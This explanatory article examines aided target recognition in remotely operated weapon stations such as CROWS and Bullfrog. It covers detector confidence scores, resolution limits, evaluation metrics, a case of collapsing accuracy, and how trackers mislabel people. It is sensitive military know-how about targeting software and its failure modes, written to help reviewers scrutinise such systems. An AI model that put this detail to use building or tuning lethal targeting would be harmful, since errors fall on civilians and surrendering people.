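# Image recognition, confidence scores and motion tracking in remotely operated weapon stations

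## What a remote weapon station is and where image recognition enters it

A remote weapon station is a gun on a motorised mount. The operator aims and fires it from elsewhere, usually inside the armoured vehicle or below the deck of the boat that carries it, and sees only through the mount's sensors. Armies bought these stations so that gunners would not have to stand in an open hatch. The best-known American one, the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station (CROWS), went to Iraq in 2004 and is now mounted on trucks, armoured vehicles and Navy patrol boats.

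For most of that history, the operator searched the camera picture unaided. Software can now find objects in the picture, label them and follow them as they move. Militaries use the term "aided target recognition" for software that marks and labels possible targets but leaves the decision to a human. Demand comes mostly from the need to counter cheap drones. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) put the price of an Iranian Shahed drone at around $35,000 and that of some interceptors at around $4 million, which makes a machine gun an attractive alternative. But the same kind of software can also mark a truck or a person, and a wrong label can then lead to the death of someone whom nobody had any right to shoot.

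### The operator's seat

The M153 version of CROWS carries a daytime video camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder, according to *Equipment Piece of the Week* (2012), an official description of the station. The U.S. Army's *CROWS second screen boosts situational awareness for vehicle crews* (2014) gives the day camera's zoom as 27-power. Zooming in narrows the view, so when a gunner has zoomed in enough to see what a man is carrying, the picture no longer shows the street around him.

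The thermal camera forms its image from heat, so it works in the dark. However, paint, markings and lettering mostly don't show up in the image, and they are often the only way to tell one side's truck from the other's. The rangefinder measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse. Distance matters for recognition as well as gunnery, because a small bird nearby and a large drone far away can fill the same few pixels.

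Some stations add radar. Shephard Media's *Smartshooter seeks US military interest in remote control fire control stations* describes one that does. According to an executive at the station's manufacturer, the radar widens the field of view and AI helps the operator with targets. Radar also transmits, however, and an enemy can detect its signals. Bullfrog, a newer American station, was designed to avoid this. Il Giornale's *Il “cannone robot” dei Marines contro gli sciami di droni* describes its sensors as entirely passive. It finds and follows targets with only cameras and processing, so it depends almost entirely on the camera images.

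The operator sees all the sensor output on a screen with cross hairs and moves the mount with a joystick. The operator cannot see anything outside the frame and learns of it only if someone in the next seat or on the radio mentions it.

The 2012 description of CROWS already lists automatic target tracking, programmed scanning of a sector and programmable no-fire zones. None of these requires the machine to recognise anything. A simple tracker follows whatever patch of the picture the operator picked, and a no-fire zone covers a set of directions regardless of who is there. Image recognition adds names for the objects in the picture. It processes the camera's picture before it reaches the screen, so the operator sees boxes already drawn on it.

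### From a speck to a decision

Suppose a dark speck rises over a tree line at dusk, several hundred metres from a parked vehicle with a remote weapon station on its roof.

The detector, the trained model that draws boxes round objects in an image and labels them, puts a box round the speck. This step probably saves the most human labour. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes how soldiers without it watch drone video for long periods, searching large stretches of terrain by eye. Boredom does not affect a detector's performance, but when the detector misses an object it draws no box, so somebody still has to look at the parts of the picture without boxes.

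The detector assigns each box a class from a fixed list: drone, bird, vehicle or person. It also attaches a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that is easy to misinterpret. If the object is not on the list, such as a kite, it will get either no box or the wrong label. The operator compares the label with the picture, and has to know what is on the list to do that well.

By "identification", soldiers usually mean working out which drone it is and whose, not just that it is a drone. Pictures are often poor evidence for this because both sides may fly the same commercial quadcopter. The deciding evidence tends to come from outside the image, such as a report that a friendly unit has a drone up, and a person has to supply it. The word is also ambiguous in this market. Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, lists identifying among the things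 that Bullfrog can do, without explaining whether that means the model of a drone, its owner, or just the label "drone", so a buyer should ask which is meant.

Meanwhile, the software builds a track, a record that links detections in successive frames as one moving object. This saves the operator from having to find the object again each time it passes behind a branch. But the label is attached to the track, so if the track shifts to a neighbouring object, the label moves with it. The operator therefore has to keep checking that the box still contains the same object.

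The software shows the operator only detections whose confidence score reaches a threshold. Somebody, perhaps an engineer months earlier, chose that threshold, and the operator may not know what it is. The operator then decides whether to fire, wait, zoom in, switch to the thermal camera, ask someone, or leave the object alone.

People confuse three questions about a speck in the image: whether something is there, what kind of thing it is, and whether this force may lawfully attack it. The detector offers evidence on the first two but very little on the third, and a better detector would not change that much, because the answer mostly isn't in the pixels. The label "person" is equally correct for an enemy rifleman, an enemy medic, a rifleman who is surrendering and a farmer. Of these, the law of armed conflict generally allows an attack only on the rifleman who is still fighting, and even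 then the attacker has to consider who else is nearby.

In the summer of 2013, Specialist Zachary Cline was operating a CROWS from the back of a vehicle in Afghanistan when the Taliban ambushed his unit. According to the U.S. Army, he put the cross hairs on what appeared to be a legitimate target, then paused and checked with his commander in the front seat, who had the same picture on a second screen. They concluded that it was no threat, and the commander ordered him not to fire. Cline thought he would probably have decided the same way alone, "but I might not have." This is one anecdote, from an article that promotes the second screen, and no recognition software was involved. But even if a detector had drawn a perfect box around the object and named its class correctly, the two men would still have had to judge whether it was a threat.

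### Counting right and wrong detections

Judging the detector's own performance requires counting how often a drone appears and how often the software reports one. In a hypothetical afternoon of test footage, a drone appears 40 times and the software reports "drone" 50 times.

| | Software reports "drone" | Software reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A drone is there | 32 hits | 8 misses |
| No drone is there | 18 false alarms | no count |

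A hit here means a correct detection, not a bullet striking something, though a brochure may use the word in both senses. A miss is an object of a listed class that the detector does not report. A false alarm is a detection where there is no object of the class named, as when the detector mistakes a gull, a branch or the edge of a cloud for one.

Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, here 32 of 50, or 0.64. Recall is the share of real objects of the listed classes that the software reports, here 32 of 40, or 0.80. In this example, more than a third of the boxes an operator sees are wrong, and the software misses a fifth of the real objects, which could include a drone above someone.

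The empty cell has no number because there is no sensible way to count the patches of sky where the software correctly reported nothing. One could divide the sky into a million patches and call the result 99.99% accurate. An "accuracy" figure for a detector therefore means little unless the maker explains how it was calculated. Precision or recall alone is also easy to inflate. Software that labels every moving object a drone will have high recall because it misses hardly any drones, while software that reports only one unmistakable drone will have a precision of 1 even if it misses all the others.

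The table also does not show whether the hits were lawful. Its numbers would be the same if five of the 32 hits were on friendly drones.

### Who selects the target

Arguments about these weapons are usually about how much the machine does before a person has a say. The Pentagon defines terms for this in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* sets them out. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but an operator watches and can step in. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets with no further action by an operator.

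Academic writers refer instead to a human "in the loop", which roughly matches semi-autonomous, and a human "on the loop", which is closest to operator-supervised. If the operator does nothing, a gun with a human in the loop will not fire, but one with a human on the loop may.

A weapon's category depends on how a force uses it as much as on its hardware. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. The airframe itself does not require an operator to make that decision. The definitions may also change, since a White House memorandum this year ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

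### The American call for aided recognition, May 2026

*CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement* is the clearest public statement of what a military wants from this software. It is a call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and it closed on 15 May 2026. CUAS stands for countering unmanned aircraft. In the first part of the call, the unit wants aided target recognition added to the existing CROWS station, first against drones, with "vehicular and man-sized targets" as a secondary focus.

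The software must detect, classify, range and track drones by day and preferably by night, from a parked or moving vehicle, against cluttered backgrounds, and despite muzzle flash and gun shake. Passive ranging is preferred, though brief use of an active rangefinder may be acceptable. A human must be in the loop, and if the recognition software fails or degrades, the station must work as well as it did without it.

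The distances and speeds in the call can be used to estimate how long that human has. The unit asks for detection at about 600 metres and engagement at no less than about 100 metres, against drones that can fly at 30 metres a second or faster. A drone coming straight in at 30 metres a second covers the 500 metres in between in about 17 seconds. In that time, the software has to draw a box and label it, the operator has to look at the picture and decide, and the weapon has to fire. This is a real argument for software help against drones, but it applies poorly to people, who need several minutes to walk the same distance (though they can shoot from where they stand).

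The call is vaguer about errors. Classification should help the operator in "determining threats versus non-threats while minimizing false positives", but the call sets no limit on false alarms or misses. It also doesn't define what the human in the loop must be able to see or do. Military Times, explaining the call, gives birds as the example of a non-threat, and a camera can often tell a drone from a bird. Whether a man-sized object is a threat is a different kind of question, but the call uses the same word for both.

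### Bullfrog, July 2026

Bullfrog automates more than an aid added to an older station. It detects, identifies and tracks a target by itself, aims, and then presents the target to an operator for approval to fire. Its maker, Allen Control Systems, announced on 20 July 2026 that the Marine Corps had chosen it for the Light Marine Air Defense Integrated System, a counter-drone system carried on two small off-road vehicles that has relied heavily on electronic jamming. The initial prototype contract is worth $6.2 million, according to TechSpot.

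Allen Control Systems says a kill can cost as little as $10, and in the July announcement it described the weapon as "already deployed" with the Army and Navy. That may be true, but "deployed" can be used loosely. Roaten, in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles*, reported a $1.5 million Army contract to fit the turret to combat vehicles for testing. The announcement gives no figures for precision, recall or false-alarm rate. Cost per kill doesn't measure any of these, because it covers only what happens after the software has picked the right object.

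Accounts of the human's role differ somewhat. TechSpot reports the company's position that a person must give the final confirmation, which puts a human in the loop. Sengupta calls the system "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop". The July announcement does not mention an operator. The company also contacted The Register, a technology news site, to clarify that Bullfrog can identify and target people but cannot engage them autonomously without human oversight, and that it has "robust software protections" against fully autonomous engagement. "Oversight" could describe either arrangement. Software protections can be changed, so a buyer needs to know who can change them. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) quotes a more general worry that these systems are not necessarily used the way their designers built them.

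TechSpot's own objection, that human approval means little, would apply even if the approval step worked exactly as the company describes. Software does almost everything before the final button press, so human oversight is reduced to one decision, possibly made under pressure and based largely on the software's analysis of the scene. The site also points to company footage in which the station switches from objects in the air to targets on the ground.

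One reply is that pressing the button was never the only point at which people exercise judgement. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that the Pentagon should stop fixating on what an operator can or cannot do after activating an autonomous weapon and should define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement. Commanders decide where to put the station, what it may be used against and in which directions. If they have closed the airspace over a base and grounded their own drones, they have settled most of the hard questions before the first box appears, and quickly approving a target correctly labelled "drone" may be good enough.

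That works for drones because someone can clear the airspace in advance, which is much harder to do with a street. With people and vehicles, the earlier decisions don't settle whether the force may attack this particular person at this moment, so the operator has to find that out at the screen. TechSpot's doubt seems right in those cases, unless the operator has the time and means to learn something the box doesn't already contain.

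## Reading a detection: how an image becomes a labelled box

The camera sets the first limit on what an operator can learn from a box. A detector receives a grid of brightness values, one or a few per pixel, and training cannot recover a detail too small to register in that grid.

### Pixels and range

The Johnson criteria are the usual standard for how much detail people need to see across an object to say what it is. John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, measured this in 1958. He counted detail in cycles, where one cycle is a dark bar next to a light one. If an observer can just make out four of these pairs across a vehicle, the camera resolves four cycles on it. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives his figures for a 50% chance of success. Observers needed about 1 cycle to detect something of military interest,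 1.4 to tell which way it faced, 4 to recognise its class (a tank or a jeep) and 6.4 to identify which member of the class it was.

A digital camera needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the dark bar and one for the light, so these figures convert into distances. Sjaardema and colleagues give the example of a small camera with pixels 10 micrometres wide behind a 10-millimetre lens, looking at an object 0.75 metres high. Each pixel covers a thousandth of the distance to the object, which is 10 centimetres at 100 metres. The object is therefore 15 pixels high at 50 metres, 7.5 at 100 metres and fewer than 4 at 200. Doubling the distance also halves its width in the image, so it covers a quarter as many pixels.

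| Task | Cycles | Pixels, at least | Distance for 50% success | Distance for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1.0 | 2 | 375 m | 214 m |
| Recognise the class | 4.0 | 8 | 94 m | 54 m |
| Identify the model | 6.4 | 13 | 59 m | 33 m |

The last column uses a calculation by Leachtenauer, who found that 90% success takes 1.75 times as many cycles as 50%. Another published version of the formula gives a factor of 3.56, which would roughly halve the distances in that column. A weapon station's lens has a much longer focal length than this camera's, and every distance in the table grows in proportion to focal length, so the ratios between them stay the same. With any lens, this object is detectable at more than six times the distance at which a viewer has a 50% chance of naming the model.

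The chance of success also falls quickly beyond the listed distance. In the version that Johnson and a colleague published in 1974, the chance is x^E / (1 + x^E), where x is the number of cycles available divided by the number needed for a 50% chance. The exponent E is 2.7 + 0.7x. At 188 metres, twice the recognition distance, x is 0.5 and the chance of recognising the object drops from 50% to about 11%, even for someone with unlimited time to look.

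These figures are rough. Johnson knew that they would shift with viewing angle and contrast, and at first nobody expected anyone outside his branch to use them. People also differ. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1969 experiment with letters and numerals in which individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the criteria "fundamentally flawed" for many modern cameras, because they depend only on the finest detail a camera can resolve and not on how clearly it shows everything coarser. All of this work concerned human eyes, so only testing can establish whether a detector needs more or fewer cycles than a person.

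Still, the criteria are a good check on a label. Suppose the software writes "T-72", a model of tank, beside an object five pixels high. By Johnson's figures, a person would struggle to tell a tank from a truck at that size. If the two look nearly the same on the sensor, a detector can't tell them apart either, and its label will mostly reflect which was more common in its training images. The label is then a guess, though it may still be correct, for example on a test range where every vehicle is a T-72.

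Enlarging the picture doesn't help. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) rescales images of vehicles at distances from 1 to 5 kilometres as if they all stood at 2 kilometres. That is a reasonable way to prepare data, but a vehicle at 5 kilometres ends up two and a half times as many pixels wide with no new detail. Better optics do add detail, which is why the U.S. Army wants to pair aided target recognition with the folded drone telescope described in its *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to 'see' farther through advanced UAS optics*.

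### From pixels to boxes

Most current detectors are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters across the image in many successive layers. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard process. Before training, people draw a rectangle round each object in a large set of images and label its class. Training then repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers until its rectangles and classes come close to the human ones.

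The resulting filters are the learned features. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels. Engineers don't choose these features, so they can include things that have nothing to do with the object. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) reports that in a widely used Army collection of vehicle images, a towed gun called the D20 and a tracked vehicle called the MT-LB always appear together, and one often partly hides the other. A model trained on those images could learn to report a D20 whenever an MT-LB is present, and this would not lower its test score as long as the test images came from the same collection.

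The network next proposes candidate boxes, often thousands, at many positions and in several shapes. It adjusts the edges of each box and scores it for every class on the list. Some detectors do this in two stages, first finding promising regions and then classifying them, while others do it in a single pass, which is faster.

The number beside the final box can hide two kinds of doubt. In YOLOv5, a common single-pass detector, the score is a product: the network's rating that the box contains any object at all, multiplied by its rating for the class. If the first is 0.9 and the second 0.6, the screen shows 0.54. A box with 0.6 for the object and 0.9 for the class also shows 0.54. In one case something is very probably there and the label is shaky, and in the other there may be nothing there at all. An operator would want to treat these differently, but the single number doesn't separate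 them. (Whether boxes scored 0.54 are right 54% of the time is a further matter, called calibration.)

The software usually produces many overlapping candidate boxes for one object, so the last step, called non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. The software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. This can also delete a correct box when two people stand close together, leaving one box for the pair. The software usually drops the runner-up label too, so a box that scored 0.54 for "truck" and 0.36 for "tank" appears on screen only as a truck.

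Image size also matters, because detectors usually work at a fixed input size. If the camera delivers a picture 1,920 pixels wide and the software shrinks it to 640, a drone that was 12 pixels wide is 4 pixels wide when it reaches the detector. The operator, looking at the full picture, may then see three times as much detail across the drone as the detector did.

### Scoring the box

To score a detector, testers have to decide when a box counts as in the right place. They use intersection-over-union (IoU), the area the predicted box and the human-drawn box share, divided by the total area the two cover. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

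Suppose the human-drawn box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. Each box has an area of 800 pixels. They overlap in an area 30 by 20, or 600 pixels. Together they cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000 pixels, so the IoU is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6. The detector's box counts as correct at the usual cut-off of 0.5 but not at a stricter one of 0.75.

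This rule is hardest on small objects. For an object 4 pixels wide and 2 high, a sideways error of one pixel gives the same 0.6, and an error of two pixels gives 0.33. The tester then records both a false alarm and a miss, although an operator glancing at the screen would have found the object easily. IoU also measures only position. Karlson and colleagues write that "it says nothing about classification ability", so the tester has to compare the labels separately.

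Average precision combines position, label and score in one figure. Suppose a set of test images contains four trucks, and the detector reports "truck" five times. The tester ranks the reports from highest to lowest score and calculates precision and recall after each one.

| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
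| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The common method sets precision at each level of recall to the best value achieved at that recall or any higher one. That gives 1.00 for the first half of the recall scale, 0.75 for the next quarter and 0 for the last quarter, because the detector never found the fourth truck. The area is 0.5 + 0.1875, or about 0.69. Averaging this figure over all the classes gives mean average precision (mAP), which most papers report in their abstracts.

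A single mAP figure leaves out much about how a detector performs. It changes with the IoU cut-off. One detector in Karlson and colleagues' study had an average precision of 90.7% at a cut-off of 0.5 and 76.2% at 0.75, on the same data. mAP also summarises performance across all confidence thresholds, while an operator works with one. It gives each class equal weight, so strong results on tanks can hide weak ones on pickups. And it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table above would leave the average precision at 0.69, so a high mAP does not show how often detections scored 0.9 are correct.

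### The list of labels

A detector's fixed list of classes comes from its training data. The Army collection just mentioned is usually called DSIAC, after the Pentagon information centre that distributes it. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning* lists ten vehicle classes in it, of which two are civilian (a pickup and a sport utility vehicle) and eight are Soviet-designed military types, including the T-72. A model trained on those ten classes has no label for an unknown vehicle, so it gives an ambulance or a tractor a wrong label or no box.

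Some class lists include a label for unknown objects. *FDCT* (2025), a study of combining several sensors, uses a second military dataset with seven classes, one of which is "UNKNOWN". This helps somewhat, but the model also learns the "unknown" class from examples, so an object that looks little like them may still be labelled an armoured carrier. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed list with large models that relate images to ordinary words, so the user can ask for an ambulance by name. Recognition is still limited by the image's resolution, because a larger vocabulary doesn't add detail to the image.

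Whoever prepares the training images decides what a label means. In a US Army exercise in late 2025, soldiers trained models to recognise "hulks", derelict vehicles on the range, so that the system would report them as tanks and generate fire orders, according to iHLS's *AI-Aided Target Recognition Tested for Next-Gen Command Prototype*. The division's commander said in ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* that they had spent the previous week on this training. Labelling hulks as tanks was sensible for rehearsing the flow of data from sensor to gun, but it would be alarming in a real battle, where a gunner should not waste a shot on a burnt-out hulk, whose crew may be lying wounded next to it.

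Even a correct label doesn't show which side a vehicle or commercial drone belongs to. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use the T-72 tank.

The gap between what a label records and what a shooter needs to know is wider for people. Human targets in the DSIAC thermal images fall into two groups, slow-moving and fast-moving pedestrians. A shooter needs to know whether someone is a combatant, a civilian, wounded or surrendering, and an image gives better evidence for some of these than for others.

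Surrender is probably the easiest to see, because the person is trying to be seen. Raised hands or a white cloth can show up in an image if there are enough pixels and nothing blocks the view, though a thermal camera may not distinguish white cloth from cloth of another colour. Even then, a detector will output only the label "person" unless someone has trained it to recognise signs of surrender. Wounds are harder to recognise. The law protects a fighter who is incapacitated by wounds and has stopped fighting, but a man lying still could be wounded, dead, asleep or taking aim, and it may take minutes of watching to find out which.

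Whether someone is a combatant depends on membership of a force, or for others on what they are doing at the time. A uniform or a rifle is evidence, and a good daylight camera at short range can show both, but police officers also carry rifles, as do farmers in some places. Civilian status has no visible sign because it mostly means the absence of those other facts, and in case of doubt a person legally counts as a civilian. Of the four, then, an image can sometimes show surrender, can suggest a wound or a weapon, and can't show civilian status. A vendor could add a class called "combatant" and the software would display that label, but the model would have learned it from clothing, posture and objects in people's hands.

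### YOLOatr: 99.6% at familiar distances, 37.7% at a new one

In *YOLOatr* (2025), Safdar, Akram and colleagues show how much a score can depend on the choice of test images. They modified YOLOv5 to find small vehicles in thermal images and trained it on DSIAC. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes DSIAC as one of the largest public sources in its thermal band, and the only one available. The images date from 2006, when drivers at a desert site drove each vehicle in a circle at 10 miles an hour while cameras filmed for a minute at a time, by day and by night, from 1 to 5 kilometres away.

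The team used four vehicles and trained the model on images from 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 kilometres. It then tested the model separately on other images from those distances and on images from 3.0 kilometres.

| | Same distances as training | 3.0 km |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified YOLOv5, mAP | 99.4% | 26.3% |
| YOLOatr, mAP | 99.6% | 37.7% |
| YOLOatr on the T-72, precision and recall | 0.996 and 0.995 | 0.699 and 0.618 |
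| YOLOatr on the sport utility vehicle | 0.996 and 0.993 | 0.562 and 0.373 |
| YOLOatr on the pickup | 1.00 and 0.999 | 0.278 and 0.435 |

The first test was much easier than it sounds. DSIAC has 18 thermal recordings of each vehicle, one by day and one by night at each of nine distances. Test images from the training distances must therefore come from the same one-minute recordings as the training images. The vehicle moves only about 15 centimetres between frames. Unless the team split each recording into separate blocks for training and testing, most test frames were nearly identical to a training frame, and a model could score well by memorising the recordings.

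In the second test the vehicles were 500 metres farther away than in any training image, which made them a sixth smaller in the picture than at the farthest training distance. Although the collection, site and vehicle types were the same, the mAP fell by more than 60 points. At 3.0 kilometres, about seven in ten "pickup" boxes and three in ten "T-72" boxes were wrong. Precision doesn't show whether the false "T-72" boxes were drawn around patches of desert or around the civilian sport utility vehicle, a difference that matters most to anyone inside that vehicle. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the loss comes from smaller targets, changed background clutter and blurred structure. They also note that they did not analyse accuracy against the false-alarm rate.

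This weakness apparently isn't limited to one model. Safdar and colleagues tabulate earlier results by Cuellar and Mahalanobis, whose detectors only had to find a vehicle, not name it. An older YOLO model scored 95.9% at the distances it was trained on, 4.0 to 4.5 kilometres, but only 3.5% at 5.0 kilometres. In the same table, another network from that study, designed for moving vehicles, scored 95% at the new distance, so the collapse isn't inevitable, at least for finding vehicles. None of these results shows that a detector would still name the vehicle correctly at a new distance.

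The paper's text also lists the fourth vehicle as a BRDM2 scout car, but its results are for a BTR70 personnel carrier. Its formula for precision begins as the formula for accuracy, a figure that means little for a detector. Its comparison table gives YOLOatr 85.5% for training at 1 to 2 kilometres and testing at 2.5 to 3.5, with ten classes. That looks like a harder test than the one that produced 37.7%, and the paper doesn't explain why the score is higher. The abstract quotes only the 99.6%, so a buyer who read no further would get the wrong impression.

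### What the C5ISR Center says about its training images

The US Army researches aided target recognition largely at its C5ISR Center, a laboratory for sensors, communications and computing. According to the center's account, relayed by the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the Army trains its models on images of relevant targets from a range of environments to help them find hidden or camouflaged targets in degraded conditions. The center has tried the software with an operational unit, adapted it for drone missions and refined it using the soldiers' comments. It plans to test the software next in a live flight at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

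Variety of environments is the right aim, given how badly YOLOatr did after one small change. But the account gives no number of images, list of classes or test scores, so it describes an intention more than a result. The Yuma test will help, but Yuma is desert, and success there would be little evidence of how the system performs in a wet forest or a town. The test also uses drones, which look down on vehicles from angles that a gun mount on a truck roof never has. In August 2025 the U.S. Army described the drone version as not yet fielded.

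Other Army documents are more open about how hard it is to get the data. In *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, a set of Army Research Laboratory slides, Tweedell warns that aided recognition "can break when encountering untrained-for scenarios" or when adversaries change their appearance or tactics, and calls obtaining relevant, labelled military data "extremely difficult". According to Intelligence Community News' *Army C5ISR Center posts AiTR RFI*, the C5ISR Center has asked industry about training partly on synthetic images as one remedy. These images are cheap to produce and come with perfect labels, but they raise a new concern that a simulated warm engine may differ from a real one.

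### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer with access to the maker can get a long way with a few questions about classes, image size and training data.

- What is the complete list of classes, and what appears on the screen when the camera points at something that isn't on it, such as an ambulance?
- Who labelled the training images, and how did they know what each object was? Someone who labelled a distant blob from the picture alone was guessing too.
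- Which of the labels would change a decision to fire, and could a person confirm that label from the same image?
- How many pixels across is the smallest object for which the maker stands behind the label? The count should come from the original image, before any enlargement, and the maker should also give the size at which the object enters the network.
- Does the label become coarser with distance, from "T-72" to "tank" to "vehicle", or does the software print the finest name it has at every range?
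- How many separate recordings, places, seasons and individual vehicles lie behind the number of training images? A hundred thousand frames may be an hour of film.
- Did any test image come from the same recording as a training image?
- What are the precision and recall for each class, at the threshold the operator will actually use, in places and at distances that were absent from training?

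## Following a moving object: how tracks are made and how they break

A detector works on one frame at a time, so its output doesn't link a box in one frame to a box in the next. A separate program, the tracker, links them and carries the label forward, even if the link is wrong.

### Sensing motion

The simplest way to find movement in video is to subtract each frame from the next. The difference is close to zero except where something moved, which leaves a patch of changed pixels. The method takes little computing and no training. But a man who stops walking vanishes from the result at once, and a large vehicle with plain sides shows up only at its front and rear edges, because the pixels between them hardly change.

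Background subtraction learns what the empty scene looks like by keeping a running record of each pixel's usual brightness. It then marks the pixels in each new frame that differ from that record. A man who stops moving is still detected for a while. If he stands still long enough, he becomes part of the learned background, and when he leaves, the software may mark the spot where he stood as a moving object.

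Radar senses motion more directly. An object that approaches or recedes changes the frequency of the echo, and the size of the change gives its speed along the line of sight. An object crossing at right angles causes almost no change, however fast it moves. Radar also shows little of what an object looks like, so designers often pair it with a camera. ExecutiveGov describes a US Navy drone-detection system, Threat Tracker, that combines radar detections with thermal images from a gyro-stabilised platform.

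Both camera methods assume a still background, but the background shifts in the picture when the camera is on a moving vehicle. In the small camera from the Johnson example, each pixel covers a thousandth of the distance, so a jolt that turns the mount by 0.06 degrees shifts the whole picture by one pixel, and every edge then differs from the previous frame. With a lens ten times as long, the same jolt shifts the picture by ten pixels. Software can estimate the shift and realign the frames, which works well when the camera has only turned. But when the vehicle drives, nearby objects cross the picture faster than distant ones. No single shift lines up both a fence post and the hill behind it, so the post can look as if it is moving.

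Wind in foliage is hard to filter out because the leaves really do move. A background model can learn that a pixel in a tree alternates between leaf and sky, but an unusually strong gust will still trigger a detection. If engineers make the model tolerate larger changes, it may miss a man moving through the same tree. Heat shimmer makes the edges of stationary objects wobble, because hot ground warms the air unevenly and the pockets of warm air bend light by varying amounts. The effect grows with distance, and zooming in enlarges it.

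CDnet 2014, a standard collection of test videos, has a category for each of these problems. Its moving backgrounds include leaves (*WisenetMD*, 2018), and its turbulence videos show scenes from 5 to 15 kilometres away (*Computational models of object motion detectors accelerated using FPGA technology*, 2023). *Combining Background Subtraction Algorithms with Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) reports results by F-measure, a kind of average of precision and recall, here counted pixel by pixel. The scores were 0.90 for moving backgrounds, 0.83 for turbulence and 0.73 for cameras that pan, tilt and zoom, as those on a weapon station do. In that last category, the method missed a third of the moving pixels.

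Those figures are old, but the problem persisted. The review *Moving Objects Detection with a Moving Camera* (2020) concluded that background models designed for static cameras could handle only small jitters or simple camera movements. *Deep Learning for Robust Motion Segmentation with Non-Static Cameras* (2021) found that most methods still performed poorly on pan-tilt-zoom video. Most current trackers avoid much of the difficulty by starting from a detector's boxes and using motion only to link them.

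### Predict, match, update

In every frame, a tracker of this kind predicts where each tracked object should be, matches those predictions to the detector's new boxes, and updates each track with the position of the box it matched. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (Chou, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example. This tracker stores the centre, width and height of each track's box and how fast each of these is changing, and it treats these rates as constant from one frame to the next.

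The prediction and the new box rarely match exactly, so most trackers combine them with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and gives more weight to the less uncertain of the two. The filter expresses uncertainty as a variance, the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical error.

Suppose a filter follows a man along a wall and measures his position in metres from one corner. (Real trackers mostly work in pixels.) The filter predicts that he is at 10 metres, with a variance of 4, so the prediction is typically off by 2 metres. The detector's box puts him at 13 metres, with a variance of 1. The gain is the share of the disagreement by which the filter corrects its prediction:

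gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 10 + 0.8 × (13 − 10) = 12.4 m

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The new estimate is closer to the measurement than to the prediction because the measurement was less uncertain. The estimate has a lower variance than either because it combines independent information from both.

Now a parked truck hides the man for two seconds. The detector draws no box, so the filter can only predict his position. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes the filter has estimated his speed as zero, so its prediction stays at 12.4 metres. Because he may have moved, the variance grows by 3 each second, reaching 0.8 + 3 + 3 = 6.8.

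When boxes appear again, the tracker rules out those too far away to be the man by accepting a match only within three standard deviations of his predicted position. This search window has to allow for errors in both the prediction and the detection, so their variances are added, giving 6.8 + 1 = 7.8. The standard deviation is then about 2.8 metres, and the window reaches about 8.4 metres either side, from 4.0 to 20.8 metres along the wall. When the man disappeared, it reached only 4.0 metres either side.

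### How a passer-by becomes "armed"

Suppose the man is carrying a rifle, the detector has labelled him "armed", and he keeps walking while behind the truck. Two seconds later the camera shows two people, an unarmed passer-by at 13 metres and the man with the rifle at 17. Both are inside the window, but the passer-by is 0.6 metres from the predicted position and the rifleman is 4.6 metres from it, so a tracker that matches by distance assigns the track to the passer-by. The screen now shows an unarmed person in a box marked "armed". This is an identity switch, an error in which a track passes from one object to another and keeps its old label.

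The error does not show in the filter's own figures. The filter updates as usual, with a gain of 6.8 / 7.8, or 0.87, which moves the estimate to 12.9 metres and cuts the variance from 6.8 to 0.87, almost as low as before the truck got in the way. The variance formula does not depend on whether the measurement came from the right person, so someone watching the uncertainty would see it fall just as the error happened.

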